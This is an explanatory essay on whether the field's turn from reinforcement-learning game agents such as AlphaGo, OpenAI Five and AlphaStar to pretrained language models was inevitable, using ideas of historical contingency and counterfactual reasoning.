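# Was the Language-Model Route to Capable AI Inevitable? Text Prediction and Reinforcement-Learning Agents

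## What are the two routes, and what would make one of them inevitable?

Most AI systems that people use in the mid-2020s to answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer are large language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set these weights by first training the network to predict text, much of it from the public web, and then training it further to be useful. The first stage is called pretraining, and the two stages together are the pretraining-first route to capable AI.

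The best-known laboratories ten years earlier were DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015. Both were putting much of their effort into training agents, which are programs that act in a game or a simulated world and learn from how well they do. Many researchers expected general AI, a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, to grow out of such agents as the worlds became richer. Within a few years the field had turned to text. Whether it had to is a historical question, but it also bears on safety, because a system that starts by imitating human writing may be easier or harder to keep to its makers' intentions than one that starts with only a score.

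### Predicting text

Language models work on tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and charges a penalty: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to it. The average penalty over a text of N tokens is the next-token loss:

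L = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the model's probability for it given everything before it. If a model has seen "The cat is on the" and gives the next token, "mat", a probability of 0.4, its loss on that token is 0.92, using natural logarithms. If it gives "mat" a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text.

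Predicting text is a modest objective, but a model trained on a large and varied body of text can get better at it in many ways. Knowing grammar and facts helps, and a model that can do a sum will predict the last line of a worked sum better than one that can't. Memory also helps, which is why Millière and Buckner start from the sceptical hypothesis that such a model only looks up and repeats what it has stored. They argue that the evidence goes against this as a full account, because models repeat some passages but also blend patterns from their training text into new output.

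The statistical approach to language is much older than OpenAI. Millière and Buckner trace it to a 1949 memorandum in which the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed machine translation by statistical methods. Later researchers estimated the likelihood of word sequences by counting word combinations in a corpus, and by 2000 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues were using neural networks to do this. In 2013 Word2Vec showed that a network trained to predict words from their neighbours learns something about meaning. For example, subtracting its vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". For longer passages researchers turned to the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time, but it was slow to train and handled long texts poorly. The transformer, introduced in 2017, uses a mechanism called attention to relate all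 positions in a sequence to one another, and trains on them in parallel. Researchers were therefore trying to predict text long before they succeeded at scale, so explaining the turn to language models requires identifying what changed.

Pretraining yields a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce five more questions if a web page that began that way would probably have continued like an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further. In OpenAI's best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters choose the better of two responses, and developers train a second model to predict those choices. They then use the second model's scores as the reward for training the first model with reinforcement learning, a technique borrowed from the other route.

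### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. It runs as a loop. At step t the agent receives a state sₜ, a description of its situation. It picks an action aₜ using its policy π, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. The environment returns a reward rₜ and a new state sₜ₊₁, and the loop repeats until the episode ends at some step T. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward:

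J(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

The E stands for an average over chance, since the same policy can earn different totals on different runs. Many versions give later rewards less weight. In the board game Go, the state is the position on the board, the action is placing a stone, and the reward is zero until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. In the simplest methods, the training program raises the probability of moves from won games and lowers the probability of moves from lost games.

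A text predictor receives a correction at every token during training, whereas a Go-playing agent may receive a single reward after two hundred moves. The text also exists before training starts. An agent has to produce its own experience by acting, and it doesn't learn the value of a move it never tries.

In a two-player game, an agent can learn through self-play, in which it plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it does. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from records of human games and then from self-play. Its successor AlphaZero used no human games and began from random weights, so of the two, only AlphaZero is strictly an agent trained from scratch.

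Machine-learning researchers regard pretraining as a form of imitation, and small errors can compound in a system trained by imitation. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) illustrates this with an experiment by Stephane Ross, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University around 2009. Ross recorded himself playing a kart-racing video game and trained a network to press the buttons he would have pressed. The network drove properly for a few seconds, then drifted to the side and fell off the track. Ross had seldom driven near the edge, so his recordings contained few examples of how to recover. Each small error put the network in a situation less like its training data, where it made a larger error. Ross's remedy was to let the network drive while he supplied the correct steering. Reinforcement learning could also correct the problem,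 by rewarding the network for staying on the track.

The language models of 2023 had similar trouble with long tasks, according to Understanding AI, and in 2024 companies began to spend a growing share of their training budgets on the stages after pretraining. The same article argues that imitation should come first because reinforcement can only strengthen successes that already occur some of the time, and language is too complex for a network to learn by reinforcement alone. This is a serious argument about language models, but it leaves open whether an agent could have become capable in some other way and learned language later.

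Both routes use a great deal of arithmetic. Training compute is the total amount used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. We can use training compute to compare the effort put into each route, but only roughly, because it leaves out salaries, data and failed attempts.

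### The sequence of events

The two lines of work ran side by side and then joined, as the dates below show. The last row is a company's judgement of its own product, as reported in *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026).

| Date | Event | Line of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Google researchers release Word2Vec; DeepMind trains agents to play Atari games from the screen image | Text; agents |
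| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go | Agents |
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer | Text |
| December 2017 | DeepMind presents AlphaZero, which masters Go, chess and shogi by self-play | Agents |
| June 2018 | OpenAI releases its first GPT, a transformer pretrained on books | Text |
| April 2019 | OpenAI Five, trained by self-play, beats the world champions at the video game Dota 2 | Agents |
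| May 2020 | OpenAI describes GPT-3, a far larger text predictor | Text |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a pretrained model with RL from human feedback | Both |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1, which RL has taught to reason at length before it answers | Both |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1 and describes how it trained the model by RL on mathematics and programming problems | Both |
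| 2026 | Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, compares the coding of its model Claude to that of the company's top engineers | Both |

A list like this makes any history look inevitable. The same eleven rows could fit an account in which text prediction was bound to win or one in which a single budget meeting decided the outcome. Fletcher and Khan try not to assume that the present situation in AI was inevitable, and they ask which decisions were small changes with large later effects. That is a sensible way to begin, but those decisions still have to be found.

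### What "contingent" means

The ordinary meaning of "contingent", that an event might not have happened, is too loose to help because it fits nearly every event. The most careful work on the word comes from the philosophy of biology. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if we could rewind the tape of life and play it again, different animals would evolve. Beatty (2006) showed in *Replaying Life's Tape* that Gould was making two separate points.

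One sense of contingency is unpredictability. Evolution may lead to different outcomes even from the same ancestors in the same environment, as if the survivors had won a lottery among equally fit forms. The other sense is causal dependence, where different ancestors lead to different outcomes even in matching environments. Beatty contrasts this with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip and whose position carries no trace of where it began. Whales, like fish, have no legs, but they still have the remains of a pelvis because their ancestors walked on four legs. Beatty also combines the two senses into one definition, which says that a sequence of events is historically contingent when the earlier states were necessary for the outcome, or nearly so, but not sufficient.

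*Historicity and Explanation* (2019) reports that he later distinguished events that are contingent upon earlier ones from events that are contingent per se. People often confuse the two. Suppose that history restarts in January 2015 with every laboratory, chip and web page in place. If agents trained from scratch come out ahead in some of the reruns, the turn to text was unpredictable from the state of the field in 2015. Suppose instead that history restarts in a world where nobody ever built the web. If no large text predictors appear there, the turn to text depended causally on the web. But the field might still have been certain to turn to text once the web existed. So even if language models depended on some accident of the 1990s, their rise in the 2010s could have been inevitable by then.

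In *Historical contingency*, Ben-Menahem (1997) places outcomes on a scale from necessary to contingent, where an outcome is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. She notes that this definition has the advantage of separating contingency from chance. An event can have causes and still be highly contingent if a small change to those causes would have prevented it. On this usage, a turn to text is closer to necessary if it would have survived the loss of any one laboratory, paper or funder, and closer to contingent if one resignation could have stopped it.

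Where an outcome falls on the scale depends on how one describes it. (Ben-Menahem's later chapter, *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009), discusses this link between necessity and description.) Beatty discusses the *Anolis* lizards that Jonathan Losos and colleagues studied on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species lives on more than one island, yet every island has a short-legged lizard that creeps along twigs, a longer-legged one that runs on tree trunks and the ground, and two other types that live on other parts of the tree. Evolution went differently on each island if one describes the results by species, but the same way all four times if one describes them by type. GPT-3 resembles one of the species, while "a very large network trained to predict web text" describes a type.

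### Inevitable results, inevitable machines

*State of the field* (Kinzel 2015) surveys a dispute among philosophers of science about inevitability. Ian Hacking gave the dispute its modern form by asking whether, if the results of a scientific investigation are correct, any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would have reached the same results. Inevitabilists say yes. Hacking's model inevitabilist is the physicist Steven Weinberg, who believes that physics will arrive at a final theory whatever culture it starts from. Contingentists think that a different science could have been just as successful. Hacking's example is Andrew Pickering's claim that a flourishing high-energy physics could have developed without quarks.

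In Léna Soler's view, the two camps really disagree only if the alternative science would be irreducibly different from the actual one and would fail to converge with it in the long run. Kinzel objects that much of the literature does not fit this description. Peter Bowler, for instance, argues that biology would have taken another course without Darwin's *Origin of Species*, but he doesn't claim that the other biology would have been as good. Similarly, someone could hold that AI laboratories could have gone on with game-playing agents into the 2020s without holding that those agents would have become as capable as language models.

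This debate also doesn't fully carry over to language models, because Hacking's question is about theories and experimental facts, not technological applications, and a language model is an artefact. But it is an ordinary scientific fact that a network of a given size, trained on a given amount of text, reaches a certain loss and can do certain things. Anyone who ran the experiment properly would find this. When somebody runs it, who pays, and what they give up to run it are matters of history. One can be an inevitabilist about the fact and a contingentist about the history, and much disagreement over language models comes from some people answering the question about the fact while others answer the one about the history.

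Kinzel also shows that inevitabilists and contingentists are closer than their names suggest. Hardly anyone thinks that a scientific result was bound to come no matter what. Even Weinberg grants that a collapse of funding could end particle physics. Inevitabilists usually defend conditional inevitability, the view that the result had to follow given certain conditions. Contingentists often say that the result depended on certain conditions and would have been different without them. These positions are compatible, but the two sides still disagree about which conditions mattered.

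But a conditional claim can become trivial if its conditions are too specific. Hacking's example is the claim that serious investigators would inevitably find that light travels at about 186,000 miles per second. Ole Rømer investigated seriously in the seventeenth century and got about 140,000. The inevitabilist may answer that Rømer would have found our value if he had used our equipment and made no mistakes, but that is nearly a tautology. It is likewise true but uninformative that any company with OpenAI's staff, money and convictions would have built GPT-3. A useful claim of inevitability holds fixed only broad conditions that many organisations shared, such as a large web and fast chips, and lets the rest vary.

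### Three claims

People who call the language-model route inevitable may have any of several things in mind. Martin (2013), in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, argues that contingency in science is a collection of distinct concepts, which differ in how something is contingent, in what is contingent, and in what it is contingent upon. If so, no single scale from contingent to inevitable can hold every position. Ben-Menahem's scale remains serviceable once one has fixed the outcome to be measured, and for the turn to text there are three outcomes worth fixing:

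- The arrival claim: someone would have built web-scale text predictors by about the early 2020s, whatever any one laboratory did.
- The order claim: text predictors would have become broadly capable before agents trained from scratch did.
- The necessity claim: no workable route to broadly capable AI could have skipped pretraining on human data.

"Broadly capable" here means able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including many that nobody trained the system for in particular.

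Each of these claims can be true while another is false, as some invented histories show. Suppose OpenAI never exists, but Google and Facebook keep enlarging their text predictors, and one of them has something like GPT-3 by 2021. Meanwhile DeepMind, with a far bigger budget for simulated worlds than it ever had in reality, produces an agent in 2019 that started from random weights and can learn most office jobs. The arrival claim is then true and the order claim is false. If DeepMind succeeds in 2045 instead, the order claim is true, but the necessity claim is still false because a route without human data exists, even though it is slow. Finally, suppose no such route exists and no company is willing to pay for a very large text predictor until 2035. The necessity claim is then true and the arrival claim is false.

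If no agent trained from scratch can ever become broadly capable, then none can do so first. Since text predictors did become broadly capable, the necessity claim implies the order claim. The reverse doesn't follow, because agents that were behind in 2020 could still have become broadly capable later. The necessity claim covers all human data, not only text, so a laboratory that reached general AI by pretraining on recorded video would not refute it.

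None of the three claims names a company, and only the arrival claim mentions a date, which is approximate. That OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 is a fact at the level of lizard species. It is almost certainly contingent, but proving that would not affect any of the claims. A one-year delay would also matter little, whereas a ten-year delay would refute the arrival claim and give agents ten more years to get ahead.

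### Evidence about what did not happen

Nobody can rerun the 2010s, so all three claims rest on indirect evidence, and we have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Hacking says inevitabilists like to challenge their opponents to show them the alternative or shut up. Aylward, in *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, objects to treating inevitabilism as the default view until someone refutes it. Kidd (2015) goes further and argues that inevitabilists lack epistemic humility. For language models, it seems best to vary the burden with the claim. The arrival claim covers a few years and a handful of organisations whose work is on record, so ordinary historical evidence can support it. The necessity claim rules out every possible alternative, known or unknown, so supporting it takes much more than observing that the alternatives haven't worked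 yet.

Independent rediscovery is the most direct evidence for the arrival claim. The historian Gregory Radick, whom Kinzel quotes, holds that the more separate lines of work reach the same conclusion, and the more independent they are, the more plausible it is that the conclusion was inevitable. His own example shows how easily such evidence weakens under inspection. In 1900 three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, announced the laws of heredity that Gregor Mendel had formulated a generation before. But the three shared influences, had all known of Mendel's work earlier in their research, and reached conclusions that only partly resembled his. AI laboratories are hardly more independent, since they read the same papers, buy the same chips and hire one another's staff. Even if several of them were training large text predictors in 2019, it would be unclear how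 many would have done so without the others' example. Rediscovery also provides little evidence for the order and necessity claims, because ten groups converging on text would not show what an agent trained from scratch could have done with their combined funding.

Another method is to change one fact in the historical record and work out what would have followed. *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin 1996), the standard collection on the subject, gives historians and political scientists six criteria for judging such arguments. One is the minimal-rewrite rule, which is to alter as few well-established facts as possible. The rule matters because, as Kinzel explains, evidence from the actual world bears on an imagined one only as far as the two are alike. No evidence can therefore bear on a scenario that rewrites all of computing since 1990. "Suppose the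 transformer paper had come out two years later" is a good minimal rewrite, but "Suppose the industry had cared about robots instead of text" is a poor one because too much else would have to be different.

Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, gives several reasons why even small changes to history are hard to reason about. The probabilities of successive events multiply, so if each event has an even chance, a story with five events has a probability of about 3 per cent, and one with eight less than half of one per cent. One change also leads to others. If Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, he would plausibly have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But a president so inclined might well have sent American forces into the Bay of Pigs invasion the year before, and then there might have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in. Removing OpenAI from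 history would also change other things, because its researchers and its backers' money would have gone somewhere else, quite possibly to a rival with the same ideas.

Finally, later events can undo a change. Lebow cites two historians who think that if the Armada had landed a Spanish army in 1588, the army would almost certainly have conquered England, but England would have thrown off Spanish rule before long. This possibility is as much a help as a difficulty for the arrival claim, because an inevitabilist expects later events to cancel such changes. The method therefore works best for short chains of events and for judging whether one event made a difference. It is weak at showing where an untaken route would have led after twenty years.

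The wording of the question also affects the answer. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign-policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when every more violent outcome became impossible. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the experts saw much more contingency when they considered the second. Anyone who asks when text prediction became certain to prevail would do well to ask separately when it became impossible for agents to prevail.

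The order and necessity claims need evidence about the route that lost, most obviously about whether anyone gave it a fair trial. AI offers more of this evidence than most episodes in the history of science. Contingentists often work with what Kinzel calls embryonic alternatives, theories that past scientists took seriously as rivals and at least partly developed before another theory won out. Steven French raises a dilemma for this approach. If the alternative is only a sketch, we can't tell whether it was a real possibility. If scientists worked it out in detail, it is simply a theory they abandoned, presumably for good reasons. The agent route was more than a sketch, since leading laboratories spent years on it, with large computers and able people, and left a published record of what their agents could and couldn't do.

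But French's argument depends heavily on the word "presumably". Researchers may drop a programme because it has stopped working or because something else has started to work faster, and only the first reason counts against the programme. Once money and talent have moved to the leading programme, the other's poor results may reflect that move more than any defect in its method, a pattern economists call path dependence. A method's results at one scale also prove little about how it will do at a much larger one, and text predictors looked unpromising for decades.

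A determined supporter of agents can also blame every failure on too little compute or too simple an environment, because "adequate resources" can only be defined by estimating what success would have taken. For the test to be fair, we have to define an adequate trial beforehand. For instance, it could require as much training compute as text predictors used in the same year and an environment varied enough for broad skills to be useful.

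## Why did leading labs bet on game-playing agents?

The people who built game-playing agents at DeepMind and OpenAI between 2013 and 2019 were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and few of them cared about the games for their own sake. The field's later turn to text doesn't show that they reasoned badly. If they did, a careful observer could have predicted the turn; otherwise, it surprised even people who followed the evidence.

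### What games offered a researcher

Success in a game is easy to measure. A program either wins a game of Go or loses it, whereas marking an essay or deciding whether a robot has tidied a kitchen properly takes judgement. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman gave this as a reason for choosing a game. He said a hard game is "very binary testable", so a team knows for sure when it has succeeded.

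Games also run on computers, so a lab can run thousands of copies day and night, and the supply of experience depends mainly on its budget. Outsiders can follow the results too, since most people understand what it means for a program to beat the Go champion, but not what a fall in next-token loss means.

The choice of game could depend on practical details. According to Brockman, his team looked down the list of the most popular games on the streaming site Twitch. League of Legends came first, but it didn't run on Linux and had no interface through which a program could play. Dota 2 ran on Linux, had an interface that the team could adapt, and had a community that already extracted data from recorded games.

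The labs also had a precedent in TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon in the early 1990s by playing against itself and became one of the best players in the world. Attempts to use the same method in chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) asked what the approach could do with modern neural networks and two decades of hardware improvements. Results over the next six years seemed to show that it could work well beyond backgammon.

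### The case in OpenAI's emails

The plainest statement of the larger hope is in two emails that Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, sent to Elon Musk in the summer of 2017. Musk was then OpenAI's co-chair and a major donor. OpenAI (2024) published the emails during its legal dispute with him.

In the section of the 12 June email headed "Self play as a key path to AGI", Sutskever argues that self-play addresses a real difficulty in teaching by trial and error. If a task is too hard, the agent never succeeds and has nothing to learn from, and if it is too easy, the agent soon has nothing left to learn. An opponent of equal strength avoids both problems. Sutskever compares agents in self-play to a group of children, who find one another challenging at any age, and says the same would hold for a group of superintelligences. Since agents can stay ahead only by outsmarting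 the others, he concludes that the solution is to become "more and more intelligent, without bound". Self-play also gives "something out of nothing", because a game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy.

Sutskever expected this to reach well beyond board games. He mentioned simulated ant-shaped robots that learned to wrestle, as a way to develop dexterity, and described work in progress on "getting agents to learn to develop a language". The idea was that agents who needed to cooperate would invent signals, so language would emerge from the simulation without anyone putting it in.

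In the email of 12 July, Sutskever wrote that neural networks had been the right idea all along and had only needed modern chips. He argued that breakthroughs tend to come from models that take seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of their work if they wait longer, so faster chips make larger breakthroughs possible. He expected the hardware to speed up tenfold every year for four or five years. In as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take two to four more years of "experimenting with this compute in a competitive multiagent simulation". On this schedule, AGI could have arrived between 2023 and 2025.

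Most of this argument, including the points about old ideas and new chips, applies equally well to a network that predicts text. Only the last step, which involves a simulation, is about agents. Someone who accepted the whole argument in 2017 could have moved to language models a year later and still accepted most of it.

The email also lists the ideas that were still missing. Sutskever asked how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another, for instance by learning to count, then multiply, then solve word problems. He also asked how to make a system curious and how to make it cope with situations unlike those it had trained on. Self-play does not obviously solve any of these problems, except perhaps curiosity. Sutskever expected researchers to find the answers if they had enough hardware.

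Both emails were requests for more chips, and a request to a donor is likely to leave out doubts. OpenAI also chose what to publish in order to defend itself. But the hope seems to have been sincere. PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2* quotes an April 2018 email to Musk from Shivon Zilis, who kept him informed about the company. After talking to OpenAI's Sam Altman, she reported that the Dota agents' rapid improvement was making people inside the company worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. Her account is second-hand, but it describes researchers drawing a conclusion about general AI from progress in one video game.

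### Atari: one method, one game at a time

DeepMind's Atari work was the first to make such hopes look reasonable. Mnih and colleagues trained a network called DQN (deep Q-network) to play seven games from the 1970s and 1980s, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The network received the score, the list of possible actions and the last few frames of the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, without any description of objects such as balls or paddles.

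DQN learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. These values have to fit together from one moment to the next:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in that state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose firing a torpedo earns no immediate points but leads to a screen where the best action is worth 10. With γ at 0.99, firing is worth 9.9. Training reduces the gap between the two sides of the equation, so the estimated values of earlier actions come to reflect the rewards they lead to. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a network that learns from them in order can become unstable. DQN therefore stored its last million frames and learned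 from random samples of them.

With the same design and settings for every game, DQN outscored earlier methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three. On Breakout it averaged 168 points against the human's 31. But on Q\*bert it scored 1,952 against 18,900, and on Seaquest 1,705 against 28,010. Mnih and colleagues attributed these failures to the games' need for strategies that extend over long periods. DeepMind published a larger study in 2015, in which its agent did better than people on most of the games, according to *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017).

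DeepMind used the same general recipe for every game but trained a new network for each one, and as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for one game could not play another well. It was also unclear how much the deep network had contributed. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2015) identified several assumptions about images built into DQN's design, and achieved state-of-the-art results with simple linear features that used the same assumptions. Some of DQN's strength evidently came from a good match between the network's structure and Atari screens, rather than from a general ability to learn.

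In the notorious game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb, jump and avoid a skull before scoring anything. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never gets that far, so it receives no reward and has nothing to learn from. The 2015 agent scored 0 per cent of the human average, according to PC Gamer. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) substantially improved results by starting the agent at points that human players had already reached.

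### Go, chess and shogi

AlphaGo also began with human experience. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind first trained a network to predict human players' moves, using 30 million positions from games on a Go server. The network predicted the move correctly 57 per cent of the time, compared with about 44 per cent for the best earlier programs.

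DeepMind then copied the network's weights into a second network and improved it by playing it against its own earlier versions. The second network beat the first in more than 80 per cent of their games. A third network learned from 30 million self-play positions to estimate who would win. During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with a tree search, which looks ahead through promising moves and replies before choosing a move. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil, a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away, and a later version beat Lee Sedol.

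In AlphaGo's search, the network trained only to imitate human moves worked better than the one trained by self-play, even though the self-play network was the stronger player on its own. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. DeepMind kept the imitating network in the finished program, so human data did more than save time at the start of training.

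AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, dispensed with human games. It used one network, with random initial weights, which took in the stones on the board and produced a probability for every move, p, and an estimate of the result, v. For each move in self-play, a search of 1,600 simulated lines of play used the network to arrive at better move probabilities, π. When the game ended with the result z, which was +1 or −1, training adjusted the network to reduce

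(z − v)² − Σ π log p

together with a small penalty on large weights. The first term makes the network a better judge of who is winning. The second makes it predict the moves that the search preferred. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which supplies better moves to predict, and the cycle repeats.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, report that after 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100 games to nil. To test the value of human data, they also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting expert moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. They concluded that pure reinforcement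 learning is "fully feasible, even in the most challenging of domains". In *AlphaGo Zero*, a post for the general public, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the program was no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge, and hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding and new materials.

Two months later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They applied nearly the same method to three games with almost no change of settings. In chess, AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, the champion program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, and it later lost none of their 100 games. In shogi, or Japanese chess, it surpassed the leading program in under two hours. It also rediscovered the openings that human chess players use most.

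This is about as strong as evidence for a learning method gets, but the claim about challenging domains depends on what counts as challenging. Go is very hard for people, but it suits a program that uses search because the rules are exact, both players see the whole board, and a simulated move has exactly the same effect as a real one. AlphaZero's improvement came from its search, which needed a perfect simulation of the game to look ahead. Nobody has a perfect simulation of running a business or treating a patient. DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game, so the network that played chess could not play Go.

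### Attempts at breadth

OpenAI tried to get a single agent to carry skills from one task to another. In December 2016 it released Universe, software that let an agent use ordinary programs as a person does, by looking at the pixels on the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. The environments included many games as well as tasks in a web browser. World of Bits, which Tianlin Shi, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues described in 2017, concentrated on the web. Its agents learned to complete tasks on web pages partly from recordings of people doing the same tasks and partly from reward, and they succeeded at a range of tasks.

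These projects were closer to what people now want from an AI agent than anything DeepMind did with Go, but they produced no famous victories. In the email of 12 June 2017, Sutskever's assessment of "rapid learning of new games" was, "Fundamentally, we're not where we want to be". The most important part of the programme for general AI was therefore going badly, and the people running it knew this.

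### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Labs used strategy video games to try to bring agents closer to the real world. In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one hero. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team can see only the parts of the map near its own units. OpenAI started with a simplified one-on-one version. On 12 June 2017, Sutskever expected to solve it in a month. Two months later, on 11 August, the agent beat some of the best players in the world.

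The agent was also brittle. It could handle situations its training had covered, and the engineers kept adding new ones. On 20 July, in an update reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever told Musk that unconventional strategies could no longer beat it. A few weeks later, a professional called Pajkatt beat it in a game by buying an item early, which the agent had never encountered in training. In the Y Combinator podcast, Brockman says OpenAI fixed this by adding that purchase to the ones the agent tried when playing against itself. OpenAI then let the public play against the agent on about 50 computers, and they found many more ways to beat it.

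OpenAI Five, which played the full team game, was a much larger effort. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it over ten months, using about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing. Its network was mostly one large LSTM, and a separate copy controlled each hero. At each of some 20,000 steps in a game, it took in about 16,000 numbers and chose among at least 8,000 possible actions. It played against its current self in 80 per cent of its training games and against older versions in the rest, so that it would keep its ability to beat them. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to nil.

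The conditions were narrower than this suggests. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI barred items that let a player control several units at once. Human-written scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities. The agent received the game state as data and never had to interpret a screen. Winning was also too rare a signal to learn from, so the team used its knowledge of the game to design extra rewards for things like collecting resources. Berner and colleagues say these extra signals were important for success.

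They then tested how well the agent played against unfamiliar opponents by opening it to the public. Over four days, OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. In about 3,100 of these wins, the opponents gave up before the end, as players often do when they are losing. Twenty-nine teams beat it, 42 times in all. This was a far better result than in 2017, and suggests that more varied training had fixed much of the brittleness when games were limited to the permitted heroes and items.

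DeepMind chose StarCraft II, in which each player builds an economy and an army. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes its agent, AlphaStar. AlphaStar placed above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's races. It played the full game, on the same maps and under the same conditions as people. This test was less restricted than OpenAI Five's, but the ranking does not show that AlphaStar could beat the best players.

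DeepMind returned to using human games for AlphaStar, two years after AlphaGo Zero had shown that Go could be learned without them. It trained AlphaStar in a league, a population of agents in which some specialised in finding the weaknesses of others. DeepMind (2019) says that the league started only with agents trained by supervised learning, that is, by imitating human games. Berner and colleagues add that AlphaStar's choices about what to build also drew on statistics from human replays.

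### How human games blur the contrast

The table shows that several of the best-known game-playing agents learned at least partly by imitation, as text-prediction models do, rather than by trial and error alone.

| System | Human games used in training | Other human help | What one trained network could play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | None | Network design suited to images | One Atari game |
| AlphaGo | 30 million positions | Exact rules and hand-designed inputs | Go |
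| AlphaGo Zero | None | Exact rules | Go |
| AlphaZero | None | Exact rules | One of Go, chess and shogi |
| OpenAI Five | None | Hand-written reward and scripted purchases | Dota 2 with 17 heroes |
| AlphaStar | Replays, to train the first agents | Statistics on what human players build | StarCraft II |

AlphaGo's first training stage was especially close to language-model training. It trained a network to maximize the log-probability of the move a human actually played, which is the same as minimizing the next-token loss with moves in place of tokens. DeepMind then improved the network by reinforcement learning. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT in the same order, first by imitating people and then by reward. This similarity counts against the claim that the field abandoned the AlphaGo recipe for language models.

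AlphaGo's first stage differed from language-model pretraining mainly in the breadth of what the system imitated. Thirty million Go positions contain information only about Go, whereas the web contains something about almost every subject people discuss, so this stage was not pretraining in the sense that matters for the necessity claim. But AlphaGo does show that a leading lab knew by early 2016 that imitation is a good way to start training an agent. Researchers could have moved from there to broader human data without changing their basic beliefs about training.

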